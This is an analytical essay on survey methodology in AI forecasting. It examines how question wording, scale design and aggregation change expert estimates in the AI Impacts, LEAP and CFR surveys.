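| Respondents think FAOL requires employers to adopt the machines | The gap narrows among people who can explain that only feasibility counts |

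Disruption alone is unlikely to explain much of the gap. When asked about fixed years, respondents gave a median probability of 30% for HLMI within 20 years and 2% for FAOL. If the two are the same event and disruption is the only reason for the lower figure, the typical respondent must think a disruption has about a 93% chance of preventing it. The average answers, 35% and 12%, would still require a chance of about 65%. Few people who expected science to collapse within 20 years would forecast when machines will take over surgery.

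Physical work doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to full automation of labor (FAOL). In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance that AI could install the electrical wiring in a new home within 17 years, sooner than they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They gave FAOL a 50% chance within 93 years.

The explanation about particular jobs is more plausible. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, which includes their own. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate is likely to give a late date for automating all jobs.

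But the same contradiction can arise when respondents consider a single occupation rather than every job at once. In 2016, the forecasts for automating AI research were 80 years among respondents who had been undergraduates in Europe, 109 in Asia and 124 in North America. The overall forecast for HLMI was 45 years, although HLMI would have to do every task better than humans, including AI research. Perhaps respondents picture an "AI researcher" as a colleague with judgment and ideas of her own, while "every task" is too abstract to picture.

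HLMI forecasts may also be too early to be consistent with researchers' other forecasts. In 2023 researchers gave a 50% chance of AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, within 27 years. They gave the same chance of HLMI within 24 years, although it is hard to see how machines could do every task before they could do this one. The three-year difference is small and could be due to chance, since only about 250 people answered each question about a single task. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the HLMI forecasts are correct and the FAOL forecasts are distorted.

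Most readers hear only about the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), not the one for full automation of labor (FAOL). Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. He therefore recommends a single forecast that combines the two forecasts.

Not every change in wording matters. In 2023 AI Impacts asked whether society should give AI safety research more priority, and for some respondents it added an example about bias in AI models to the definition. Both groups gave practically the same answers. Respondents can easily ignore an extra example in a long definition, but they have to think about "tasks" or "occupations" to answer a question about them.

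### How much depends on the analysis

To turn thousands of answers into one date, an analyst has to fit a curve to each person's three points and then combine the curves. Adamczewski tested both steps.

The choice of fitted curve made little difference. AI Impacts had used gamma distributions, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, which usually can't pass through three given points exactly. Some fits were very poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance of the event within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma distributions with curves that match all three points, but the combined forecast barely changed, probably because most of the original fits had been acceptable. The fitting therefore doesn't explain the gap between fixed years and fixed probabilities, which also appears in the raw medians.

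How the curves are combined matters much more. AI Impacts takes the average probability for each year, whereas Adamczewski takes the median. Suppose seven of ten experts are certain FAOL will be feasible by 2200 and the other three are certain it won't. The average probability is 70% and the median is 100%. The average can't reach 80% until at least one of the three doubters gives a probability above zero, but the median is 100% whatever they answer.

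Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would not work, because AI Impacts recorded answers such as "never" as 100 million years. Among respondents given fixed probabilities, the median time until a 50% chance of FAOL was 70 years, but the average was about 784,000 years. Three such answers among nearly 400 people could produce that average.

The table shows the effect on the 2023 results.

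| Analysis | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, average probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The FAOL date for a 50% chance is 2110 in this analysis and 2116 in the published paper, a trivial difference for such a distant forecast. Going by the 80% dates, experts could appear to consider full automation likely by 2103 or only by 2843, depending largely on how the analyst treats a minority of doubters. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is better than the average. He also tried averaging the odds, which gives more weight to extreme views, but this failed because so many fitted probabilities were indistinguishable from 0% or 100%.

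He also found that the experts' probabilities for FAOL by 2080 or 2100 formed one large group near 0% and another near 100%, which he calls extreme polarisation. Their probabilities for HLMI showed no comparable split in any year. If FAOL and HLMI mean nearly the same thing, then whether researchers' forecasts about automation are polarised depends on which term the survey uses.

Part of the split over full automation of labor (FAOL) could come from the question format. When asked about fixed years, the median respondent gave a 10% chance of FAOL within 50 years. When asked about fixed probabilities, the median respondent expected the chance to reach 50% after 70 years. Combining the later forecasts from the first format with the earlier ones from the second could widen the gap between the two clusters. Adamczewski could check this by plotting each format separately. He acknowledges that,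 given such large effects, purists might prefer to call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of divided.

Researchers gave very different forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) even when they were asked the same question in the same format. When asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the middle 70% of respondents gave answers from 4% to 75%. When asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI, the middle 70% gave answers from 7 to 50 years. The randomly assigned format can't explain these ranges, which are much wider than the gap between the two formats. Respondents' backgrounds account for some of the difference. In 2016, people who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74, although both groups included people given each format.

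### Four questions about extinction

Wording can also affect answers about very bad outcomes. In 2023, AI Impacts asked most respondents one of three questions about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In a separate question, respondents assumed that HLMI would exist and divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects, from extremely good to extremely bad.

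| Question, shortened | Respondents | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| The effect of HLMI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 9.0% | 5% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so answers to the third question should not be higher than answers to the first. The average for the third was 3.2 points higher than for the first, about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Naming a cause probably makes the outcome easier to imagine. The fourth question had the lowest average, although it covers any outcome as bad as extinction. Respondents to that question could see four other outcomes, and any percentage points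 they gave to those reduced the number left for the worst one.

Most of this doesn't show in the medians, because many people answer in round numbers such as 5% or 10%. Rounding can also exaggerate changes in the median over time. Between 2023 and 2024, according to Portfolio, the median for the first question doubled from 5% to 10%, while the average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

AI Impacts points out in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods that everyone who completed the 2023 survey answered two of these four questions. Since all four medians were 5% or 10%, it considers it a robust finding that the median researcher sees at least a 5% risk. This is good evidence that the result didn't come from a single badly worded question. However, all four questions asked for a percentage, so they can't show whether another kind of scale would have given a different answer.

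There is evidence that the scale can greatly affect answers. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Graduates who saw example odds of rare events gave estimates that were lower than others' by almost a factor of a million, roughly the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million. On a percentage scale, people who consider a risk tiny may write 1% or 5% because those numbers look small. Examples such as the odds of rare accidents show them how much smaller a probability can be, but may also make their estimates too low.

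AI researchers are used to working with numbers, so the effect on them might be smaller. Those who had thought more about AI risks also tended to give higher estimates, which makes it less likely that a few examples would lower their answers to almost zero. AI Impacts could test this by giving a random subset of its next sample an odds scale.

### When wording would change a forced choice

None of these respondents had to choose between two opposite forecasts, but under the threshold model their probabilities determine which one they would have picked.

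Two random halves of the same population could give opposite majorities in a forced choice on the statement "HLMI will be feasible by 2043", if their choices followed from their survey answers in 2023. With fixed probabilities, at least half of the respondents put the 50% date in 2043 or earlier, so they should pick the statement or be exactly undecided. With fixed years, at least half gave HLMI a probability of 30% or less of being feasible within 20 years, so they should pick the opposite. An expert who had to choose without giving any numbers might think about the question in either way, or in neither.

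Wording has the most influence on forced choices when many experts are near 50%, as they were on whether HLMI would arrive within a few decades. The largest wording effect in this research, the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million for extinction, would disappear in a forced choice between "AI will cause human extinction" and "AI will not", because people giving either estimate would pick "will not". The results would also leave out most of what readers would want to know about the risk.

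A forced choice between a good and a bad future would also hide that most respondents in 2023 saw a real possibility of both. That year, 68.3% thought that good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, so a survey writer might have reported that about two thirds were optimists and one third pessimists. But 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

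One AI Impacts question offered opposite answers with a middle option, although it asked about preferences instead of forecasts. It asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future. In 2023, 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. Without the middle option, support for faster progress could have been anywhere from 38% to 65%, depending on how the 27% answered. In 2024 the figures were 34%, 29% and 34%, and a forced choice might well have shown an even split, hiding the 29% who preferred the current speed.

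These calculations assume that people choose according to the probabilities or preferences they have already stated. The experiments with basketball games and invented politicians showed that they often don't. AI Impacts could test this with researchers by adding a third random group to its survey and asking its members only to choose between "HLMI will be feasible by" a given year and "HLMI will not be feasible by" that year.

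## The three-scenario question in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

AI Impacts could measure wording effects because it gave random groups different versions of its questions. In 2025 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked everyone the same question about slow, moderate and rapid progress, so its results alone can't show how much the wording mattered. Critics soon found problems with the question and with how the Forecasting Research Institute reported the answers. The institute could correct its reporting, but what some respondents meant is still unclear.

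### Who is on the panel

The institute launched LEAP in June 2025 and surveys the panel about once a month. Murphy and colleagues wanted experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, so they invited highly cited computer scientists, leading economists, technical staff at AI companies, and researchers at think tanks. Of the roughly 4,000 people on their lists, 280 completed at least one of the first three surveys. Others joined because an invited expert recommended them. Of the 339 experts, 119 were policy specialists, 76 were computer scientists, 76 were industry employees and 68 were economists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

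Because so few invitees took part, those who did could differ from the rest. In the first survey, 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, or worked on related topics such as AI safety, compared with 14% of invitees. Staff of leading AI companies made up 8% of respondents but 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues weighted the responses to correct for these differences, and the results barely changed. Weighting can't correct for unrecorded traits, such as how much someone enjoys forecasting.

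Each survey has five or six forecasting questions, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each one. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations.

### The scenarios and the results

Respondents estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the best match for the general level of AI progress. The scenarios covered what AI would be able to do, whether or not anyone used it. AI counted as able to do a task only if it cost no more than a human professional and, in most cases, was at least as reliable. The scenarios took up most of three pages, and the table gives some of their contents.

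| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | AI handles about half of those that take a person eight hours | AI handles almost all that take up to five days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
| Research | AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Automated labs with human assistants make rapid but incremental advances | AI does years of research in days, weeks or months |
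| Novels | Need heavy rewriting by a person | Need only a publisher's normal editing | Could win a Pulitzer Prize |
| Cars | None can drive itself everywhere | Can go anywhere a human driver can | Are also 99.9% safer than human drivers, and can go off-road |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do so in any American home, as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |

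Respondents divided 100% among the three scenarios and could not answer "none of these". In the instructions, the institute acknowledged that AI might progress slowly in some areas and quickly in others, and asked for the scenario that fitted best overall. The institute plans to ask the panel in December 2030 which scenario best matches AI's progress, and then to compare the votes with the forecasts.

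On average, experts expected 28% of the votes to go to slow progress and 23% to rapid progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. Superforecasters and the public also gave moderate progress the largest share. The groups differed mainly on rapid progress.

| Group | Average share for rapid progress | Middle half of answers | Top tenth of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 23% | 10% to 30% | 50% or more |
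| Superforecasters | 14% | 5% to 19% | 35% or more |
| Public | 26% | 12% to 35% | 50% or more |

### How slow is the slow scenario?

Critics objected that even the slow scenario assumes large gains over the AI of 2025, including robots that can load a dishwasher. A respondent who expects AI in 2030 to be much like AI in 2025 has no scenario that describes her view. The scenarios may also have influenced people who had no firm view. When even the slow scenario includes household robots, a respondent may take "moderate" to be the normal expectation because it is in the middle.

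The instruction to choose the best match partly answers this objection. Read literally, the scenarios are contraries, because all three would be false if AI stopped improving. But that outcome is closest to the slow scenario, so the sceptic can give the slow scenario 100%. One of the report's authors made this point in reply to the critics. He also argued that more scenarios would make the survey longer and the answers less careful, and that other questions covered a wider range of outcomes.

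This reply shows that sceptics had an answer they could give, but that answer is ambiguous. Someone who expected no progress and someone who expected exactly what the slow scenario describes would both choose slow, so the 28% covers very different views of the future.

It also doesn't rule out that the range of scenarios influences people without a firm view. The institute could test this by giving a random half of the panel a fourth scenario, in which AI hardly improves after 2025. If people choose the scenario closest to what they expect, the new one should take votes only from the slow-progress scenario. If it also reduced the shares for moderate and rapid progress, the range of scenarios must have affected the answers.

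Some parts of the slow scenario are more ambitious than others. METR's central estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon is about 12 hours, already longer than the scenario's eight-hour jobs, although METR's tasks are tidier than most freelance work. The estimate doesn't show that robots will soon be able to load dishwashers. Respondents disagreed about the moderate scenario. One wrote that it sounded "completely achievable even today" if companies made proper use of the latest technology, but was less sure about the robots. Another thought that both the moderate and rapid scenarios would require a "massive paradigm shift".

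If AI can do a week's programming in 2030 but robots still struggle with dishes, two panelists who agree on all the facts may vote for different scenarios.

### How "best match" became "will happen"

The scenario that best matches the world of 2030 may still describe it badly. Suppose an expert sees an 8% chance that AI will do everything in the rapid scenario, and a further 12% chance that it will fall short of that but end up closer to rapid than to moderate. She would then give rapid a 20% chance of being the best match, even though she sees only an 8% chance that it will come true.

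The institute's announcement of the results, *Introducing LEAP*, left out this distinction. According to the announcement, the average expert saw a 23% chance of a scenario in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes every human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* likewise presented the figure as the odds experts gave to the technology leaders' timeline.

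The original report by Murphy and colleagues described the forecasts inconsistently. One passage kept the qualifier, referring to the chance that the world would "most closely" mirror the rapid scenario. But the summary described the 28% for slow progress as the chance that AI would plateau near its current level with few improvements, even though the slow scenario included robots making coffee.

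The institute agreed to restore the qualifier. Correcting the text was enough because the error was in the reporting and did not affect the respondents, who had seen the words "best matching" in the question.

### Why a share of votes is not a probability

A more serious problem is that panelists estimated a share of votes, and the original report treated their answers as probabilities. An election forecaster may expect a candidate to get 55% of the vote and give her a 90% chance of winning. Similarly, a panelist who expects 55% of the panel to choose slow progress may be almost certain that progress will be slow.

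To see how far the two can differ, let p be the probability that an expert gives to slow progress. Let a be the share of the panel that she thinks will vote for slow if progress really is slow, and b the share that she thinks will vote for slow if it isn't. Her expected vote share is:

expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

The table applies this to three invented experts. For simplicity, each expects one particular vote if progress is slow and another if it isn't.

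| | Ada | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of slow progress | 90% | 90% | 56% |
| Share voting slow if progress is slow | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Share voting slow if it isn't | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Expected share for slow | 90% | 56% | 56% |
| Most likely share for slow | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Probability that most panelists vote slow | 90% | 90% | 56% |

Ada and Ben have the same belief about AI, but Ben expects a split panel, so his expected share is 34 points lower. Carla is much less sure than Ben that progress will be slow, but has the same expected share. If the experts report the most likely share instead of the expected share, Ada and Carla both answer 100%.

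If an expert thinks, as Ada and Carla do, that everyone on the panel will recognise what happened, her expected share for slow progress equals the probability she gives it. The two can also be equal by coincidence, if she expects mistaken votes for and against slow progress to balance on average. For example, an expert who sees a 50% chance of slow progress, and thinks one panelist in five will get it wrong either way, expects a 50% share. The expected share is the probability that a randomly chosen panelist will vote for slow progress, so it depends on how people will judge AI as well as on what AI will do.

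The panel's scoring rules give experts an incentive to report the expected share instead of the most likely one, but the incentive can be weak. Murphy and colleagues score estimates like these by squared error, which is lowest on average when people report their expected value. If shares run from 0 to 1, Ada's expected error is 0.09 if she answers 90% and 0.10 if she answers 100%, a difference she would hardly notice. Carla's incentive is much stronger, since answering 100% instead of 56% would raise her expected error from 0.25 to 0.44.

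A question about votes also distorts the disagreement between experts. Suppose one expert gives slow progress a 90% chance and another gives it 10%, but both think one panelist in five will judge wrongly. They would expect 74% and 26% of the panel to vote for slow progress, so a gap of 80 points shrinks to 48. If both instead report the most likely share of votes, they answer 80% and 20%. In either case, an analyst who treats the answers as probabilities would think the two experts agreed more than they do.

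### Which question did people answer?

These calculations assume that respondents noticed they were forecasting a vote, but many may not have. The instructions were to select the scenario that best represented their own views, although the question was about what the panel would choose. At least one superforecaster has since said that he misread the question.

The explanations that respondents wrote also make it unlikely that everyone was forecasting a vote. Murphy and colleagues print eight examples for this question, and none mentions how panelists will vote. One expert gives a roughly 35% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. Only one explanation is about how people will judge the outcome. It predicts that public opinion will stay divided because AI will be excellent at some tasks and surprisingly bad at similar ones. Someone with that view should expect a split vote. Eight examples chosen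 by the researchers can't show how common the confusion was.

In late 2025 the institute rewrote the relevant passages. The corrected report says the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose rapid progress as the closest match. The new wording describes the question accurately, but readers still can't tell whether a respondent who wrote 23% meant a share of votes or a probability. The error affects one of 18 questions, and the report's other main findings don't depend on it.

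Asking experts to predict how the panel will vote gives the institute a result to score. If they had given only the probability of each scenario, the institute might have no way to score them, because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed. Asking about the vote also makes the forecast less dependent on one person's standards, since an expert who would call any progress rapid can still predict that the other panelists won't.

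A better survey could ask each expert for her own probability for each scenario, and then for the probability that it will be the panelists' most common choice. The institute could score the second answer, and readers could use the first to learn what she thinks about AI.

### Asking whether most of the panel will agree

Intersubjective resolution means settling a forecast by what a panel later judges to have happened. Murphy and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for methods that score a person by comparing her answers with other people's, so they list the scenario vote under "ground truth", although the vote is a matter of opinion.

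The panel's AGI question of April and May 2026 used a vote in a way that is easier to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that most panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. This is a yes-or-no event, so the answer is a probability and doesn't depend on the size of the majority. Such a question would also have recovered Ben's belief about slow progress, as the last row of the table shows. He thinks slow progress would win 60% of the vote if it happened and 20% otherwise, so the 90% chance he gives it of winning a majority is also the chance he gives it of happening.

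To count as AGI in the question, a commercially available system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote in the institute's summary instead requires AI to outperform the best humans at the vast majority of such tasks. Readers who rely on the footnote would think the panel had forecast a harder achievement.

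The median expert gave such a majority an 80% chance. If it forms, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance.

These dates apply only if the panel agrees before 2100. An expert who gave all the median answers would put the overall chance of agreement by 2050 at 40% (80% × 50%). Her estimate would reach 50% only around 2057, assuming it rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. The headline that experts expect AGI by 2050 therefore gives an earlier date than their answers support.

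The date when most of the panel agrees that AGI exists may also differ from the date AGI arrives. If an expert expects AGI in 2040 but thinks sceptics will prevent a majority until 2045, her correct answer is 2045. An expert who thinks the panel will be easily impressed would give a date earlier than her own forecast for AGI.

The panel may also change. In 2025 Murphy and colleagues promised at least three years of surveys, too few to reach the scenario vote in December 2030. If LEAP no longer exists by then, the institute plans to recruit a similar panel. By the 2050s, most of the people deciding whether AGI exists will probably not have made the forecasts.

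### Comparing the scenarios with other questions

Defenders of the scenario question have argued that if its framing had a large effect and made experts sound too optimistic, their answers about rapid progress should be out of line with their forecasts on the panel's other questions. This is a fair test, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison. The institute has said that it is testing framing within LEAP and will release the results.

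The published figures allow only rough comparisons, such as one between experts and the public. The public predicted less progress than experts in 71% of the 68 forecasts that Murphy and colleagues compared. For example, experts gave a 32% chance that AI would be at least as important as the Industrial Revolution by 2040, while the public gave 22%. But the public expected a larger share of experts to vote for rapid progress than the experts themselves did. Perhaps people who found the scenarios hard to judge divided their percentages more evenly, which would raise a low figure toward one third. The public may also have had a different idea of how experts would vote.

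In 2025 the median expert expected 20% of the panel to choose rapid progress in 2030. In 2026 the median answers to the AGI question implied a 20% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists by 2039. These answers are compatible if the first is a share of votes, since 20% of panelists could choose rapid progress without a majority believing that AGI exists. They would be hard to reconcile if it were the probability that the scenario will come true, because the rapid scenario also requires skilled robots and so looks harder to achieve than AGI, yet it got the same figure nine years earlier. However, the 2026 figure combines median answers that may come from different people, and the panel's views changed between the two surveys.

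The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed economists for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which comes closest to asking directly about similar scenarios. Economists gave moderate progress a 47% probability of most closely matching the world in 2030, and rapid progress 14%. The wording keeps the qualifier, and respondents give a probability. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports 39% for slow progress among economists, 38% among AI experts, 45% among superforecasters and 41% among the public. The 39% is the average probability economists gave slow progress, but readers could mistake it for the share who picked that scenario because he writes that respondents chose among the scenarios.

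| | LEAP experts: share of votes | Economists: probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 28% | 39% |
| Moderate | 49% | 47% |
| Rapid | 23% | 14% |

The figures for moderate progress are almost the same, but LEAP's experts gave about ten points less to slow progress and nine points more to rapid. The difference between votes and probabilities could explain part of this. If the experts thought that some panelists would vote roughly at random, the vote shares they expected would all move towards one third. That could raise rapid progress from 14% to 23%, but only if almost half the panel voted at random. It couldn't lower slow progress from 39% to 28%, because 28% is below one third.

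Something else must therefore have contributed. The two surveys had different respondents and took place at different times, and LEAP's experts may have expected their colleagues to be too impressed by AI. To separate these explanations, the institute would have to split the same panel randomly in half and show both halves the same scenarios, asking one half to estimate each scenario's share of votes and the other to estimate its probability.

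## The split answers in the Council on Foreign Relations survey of 2026

LEAP panelists who expected neither slow nor rapid progress could give most of their percentages to a moderate scenario. The CFR survey used a scale with labels only at its two ends, and few respondents chose the middle. The answers form two groups, but it is less clear that the respondents in those groups hold opposite beliefs.

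### Who answered and what CFR asked

CFR emailed its own members and those of the Council of Councils, its international network of foreign policy institutes. It received 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026, but only 237 people answered every section. Among those who gave their profession, 28% worked mainly in international relations or security studies and 17% in AI or computer science research. On a five-point scale, 73% rated their familiarity with international relations at four or five, while only 39% rated their familiarity with AI's technical development that highly. The results therefore show what foreign policy experts expect, and AI researchers might answer differently.

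The first question, which was compulsory, was "By 2035, how concentrated or diffused do you expect frontier AI capabilities to be?" Respondents answered with a slider from 0 ("2-3 actors capable of building frontier systems") to 100 ("dozens of actors with independent frontier development capacity"). Frontier AI is the most advanced AI at a given time, and CFR told respondents to treat it as a moving target. Respondents then rated their confidence on a five-step scale from "not confident" to "extremely confident". A second pair of questions covered international AI governance in the same format, with a slider from common, enforced rules to a separate framework for each major country.

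### How a scale became a choice

Respondents could put the slider anywhere between concentration and diffusion, so they did not have to choose one. Brandt and Segal later divided the answers at 50. They described the 46% on one side as foreseeing two to three actors, and the 54% on the other as foreseeing dozens.

Cutting a scale at its midpoint is most misleading when many answers are close to it, as they were in the invented panel of hesitant experts. In this survey, only 10% of respondents scored between 40 and 60, compared with about 20% if answers had been spread evenly. However those 10% were split around the midpoint, at least 44% of respondents scored above 60 and at least 36% below 40.

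It is less certain which group is larger. If Brandt and Segal had cut the scale at 60 instead of 50, the share for diffusion could have been as low as 44%. Even in a random sample of 362 people, the margin of error on 54% would be about five points.

The governance answers formed a single cluster. On a scale where 100 means full coherence, the mean was 32 and the median 29. More than 80% of respondents answered below 50, and Brandt and Segal report them as expecting fragmented governance. Dividing the scale at 50 may overstate agreement here, because it groups someone at 45, who expects some common rules, with someone at 5, who expects almost none.

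CFR split both scales at the midpoint because it had built the project around four futures, such as "Regulated Bipolarity", which combines concentrated capability with coherent governance. The two splits assign almost every respondent to one of the four. But none of the four fits a world with ten frontier developers or an expert who doesn't know.

### What a score of 55 means

An expert who sets the slider to 55 could be using it in several ways. The table compares three of them and shows what a score of 85 would mean in each.

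| How she uses the slider | Score of 55 | Score of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| To estimate the number of actors | About 11 actors | About 24 actors |
| To give the chance that there will be dozens | 55% | 85% |
| To get past a compulsory question | "I don't know" | A guess |

The first row takes "2-3" as 2.5 and "dozens" as 36, and assumes that equal distances on the slider multiply the number of actors by the same factor:

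number of actors = 2.5 × 14.4^(score/100)

If equal distances instead add equal numbers of actors, a score of 55 means about 21 actors and a score of 85 means about 31. CFR didn't tell respondents which rule to use. At 55, the expert counts as someone who foresees dozens of actors, whatever number she had in mind.

Scores of 55 were rare, but more typical scores have the same problem. Brandt and Segal give a median of 67 for respondents aged 35 to 49, the age group most inclined to expect concentration. They reversed the scale for this figure so that high scores mean concentration, which makes 67 equivalent to 33 on the slider respondents saw. A respondent at 33 who was estimating the number of actors expected about six by the first rule and about 14 by the second, but CFR counts her in its summary among those who foresee two or three.

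Because the published scale is reversed, a reader who compared the published 67 with the questionnaire would wrongly think that this age group leaned towards diffusion. The governance scale is also reversed, so a mean of 32 for coherence is a mean of 68 on the original slider, where 100 stood for fragmentation. Reversing a scale doesn't change the share of answers between 40 and 60 or the number of peaks, but anyone who combines the published figures with the original answers has to subtract one set from 100 first.

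CFR also left "actors" undefined. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal describes AI today as bipolar, dominated by the United States and China, but names three American companies as the largest sources of AI innovation. An expert who expects nothing to change by 2035 might give a score close to 0 if she counts countries and a noticeably higher one if she counts companies.

### Two theories of AI or two meanings of "diffusion"

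Brandt and Segal think the two peaks probably reflect two theories among respondents. In the first, scaling laws hold, meaning that larger models, more data and more computing power keep improving AI at a predictable rate. Frontier AI then stays expensive, and few can afford to build it. In the second, new methods or chips make frontier models smaller and cheaper, so many more developers can build them.

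These theories are more compatible than they sound. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that reaching a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can reach it. For instance, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same money buys better performance over time, so the biggest spenders can stay ahead while their earlier achievements spread to everyone else.

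Suppose that by 2035 the cost of matching the best model of 2026 has fallen from $1 billion to $10 million. Three companies can spend $100 billion on a model, and fifty others can spend $1 billion. All 53 can match the best model of 2026, but only three can build the best model of 2035. An expert who foresees this should score 0, because CFR defined the frontier as moving over time. Another expert with the same forecast might score 100 if she forgot the definition and thought of the models she uses now.

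Experts who believe both that scaling laws will hold and that AI will become much cheaper can disagree on the main question, which is whether spending more than everyone else will still buy a lead in 2035. The leaders lose their advantage if performance reaches a ceiling, as it did for programs that recognise handwritten digits, which have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. Pilz and colleagues also point out that leading developers can publish their models' parameters, so that others don't have to pay for the training.

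Brandt and Segal's full report, unlike their shorter article, also allows that respondents may have understood "diffusion" differently, and another survey result may reflect this. More than 65% of respondents said that a major open-source release would make frontier capabilities more diffused. Some of them may have been thinking of access to AI, since downloading a model doesn't give anyone the "independent" capacity to develop one, which the slider's label required. But the questionnaire described a release that matches the frontier, and whoever built such a model would be one more frontier developer, so the answer also fits the strict meaning.

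### Whether the slider made the peaks

A general preference for the ends of a scale seems too rare to explain CFR's result. In *A political spectrograph*, a study of Americans' political views that also used sliders, about 2% of 508 respondents chose the endpoints more than half the time. The researchers had discouraged this, so the natural rate may be higher.

The governance slider is a better test of whether respondents were generally drawn to the ends of the scale, because the same people answered it in the same format a minute or so later. More than 80% gave coherence a score below 50 and 52% gave it a score below 30, so at least 28% chose a score from 30 to 49. CFR's respondents were therefore willing to give moderate answers. If they were generally drawn to the ends, their scores should have been more extreme than a cluster around 30.

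The labels on the two sliders were not equally extreme. One described an ideal that few experts expect to see by 2035, common rules that all major countries follow and enforce. "2-3 actors" and "dozens of actors" are both outcomes that an expert might literally expect, so she can move the slider all the way to the end. If CFR had labelled the ends "1 actor" and "300 actors", the multiplying rule would have placed an expert who expects two or three actors at 16 instead of 0, and one who expects 36 actors at 63 instead of 100. Some of the distance between the peaks therefore comes from CFR's choice of labels and would shrink with wider labels, even if every expert's forecast stayed the same.

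The slider's starting position could also have affected the answers. The survey designer decides where the slider starts, and CFR doesn't say what it chose. *Where Should I Start?* reports that when sliders with 101 positions started at 25, 50, 75 or 100, significantly more people gave that value as their answer. A slider that started at 50 would thus probably have added answers to the middle. The effect may be weaker in this survey because CFR appears to have used SurveyMonkey, whose slider records no answer until the respondent moves it, clicks on the scale or types a number, according to SurveyMonkey's *Slider Question*. Respondents with no view couldn't just leave the slider at 50, and some may have moved it to one side to get to the next question, which would have reduced the number of answers in the middle.

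### Extreme scores and low confidence

Brandt and Segal call the respondents "opinionated" because of the two peaks, but also report "a high degree of epistemic humility" in their answers about confidence. These descriptions conflict if the slider measures probability, since a person who gives dozens of actors a 90% chance is already expressing confidence. They are consistent if the slider records a best guess, since an expert can set it to 90 because she thinks dozens of actors is the most likely outcome and still say she isn't at all sure.

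How divided the experts are depends greatly on whether their scores are probabilities or best guesses. Suppose that 54% of them score 90 and the other 46% score 10. If each score is the probability that there will be dozens of actors, disagreement between experts accounts for 64% of the total variance under the formula from the introduction. If the scores are best guesses, and each expert gives her own side only a 60% chance, disagreement accounts for 4%, although the chart of slider scores would look the same.

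The respondents' low reported confidence suggests, though not conclusively, that their scores were best guesses and that the panel was more uncertain and less divided than it looks on the chart. CFR asked how confident respondents were in their "estimate", and someone who scored 85 could be unsure whether the right score is 70 or 100 while having no doubt about diffusion. Others may have reported low confidence because it seemed the proper attitude to a forecast nine years ahead. An analyst with the individual answers could check whether people near the ends of the scale were more confident than the rest. If they were less confident, it would be hard to describe them as two firm camps.

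The respondents also thought particular events would change their estimates. More than 60% said nationalisation of a leading AI company or a serious accident would lead to concentration. People with firm views should also respond to events of that size, so this is only weak evidence that the respondents' views were tentative.

### Younger and older experts

Answers varied with age, which suggests that the split wasn't just noise. Of the 65 respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected concentration, compared with 53% of the 64 respondents aged 50 to 64 and 32% of the 95 aged 65 and over. The gap between the youngest and oldest of these groups is nearly four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. If most people had moved the slider arbitrarily, age would have made little difference.

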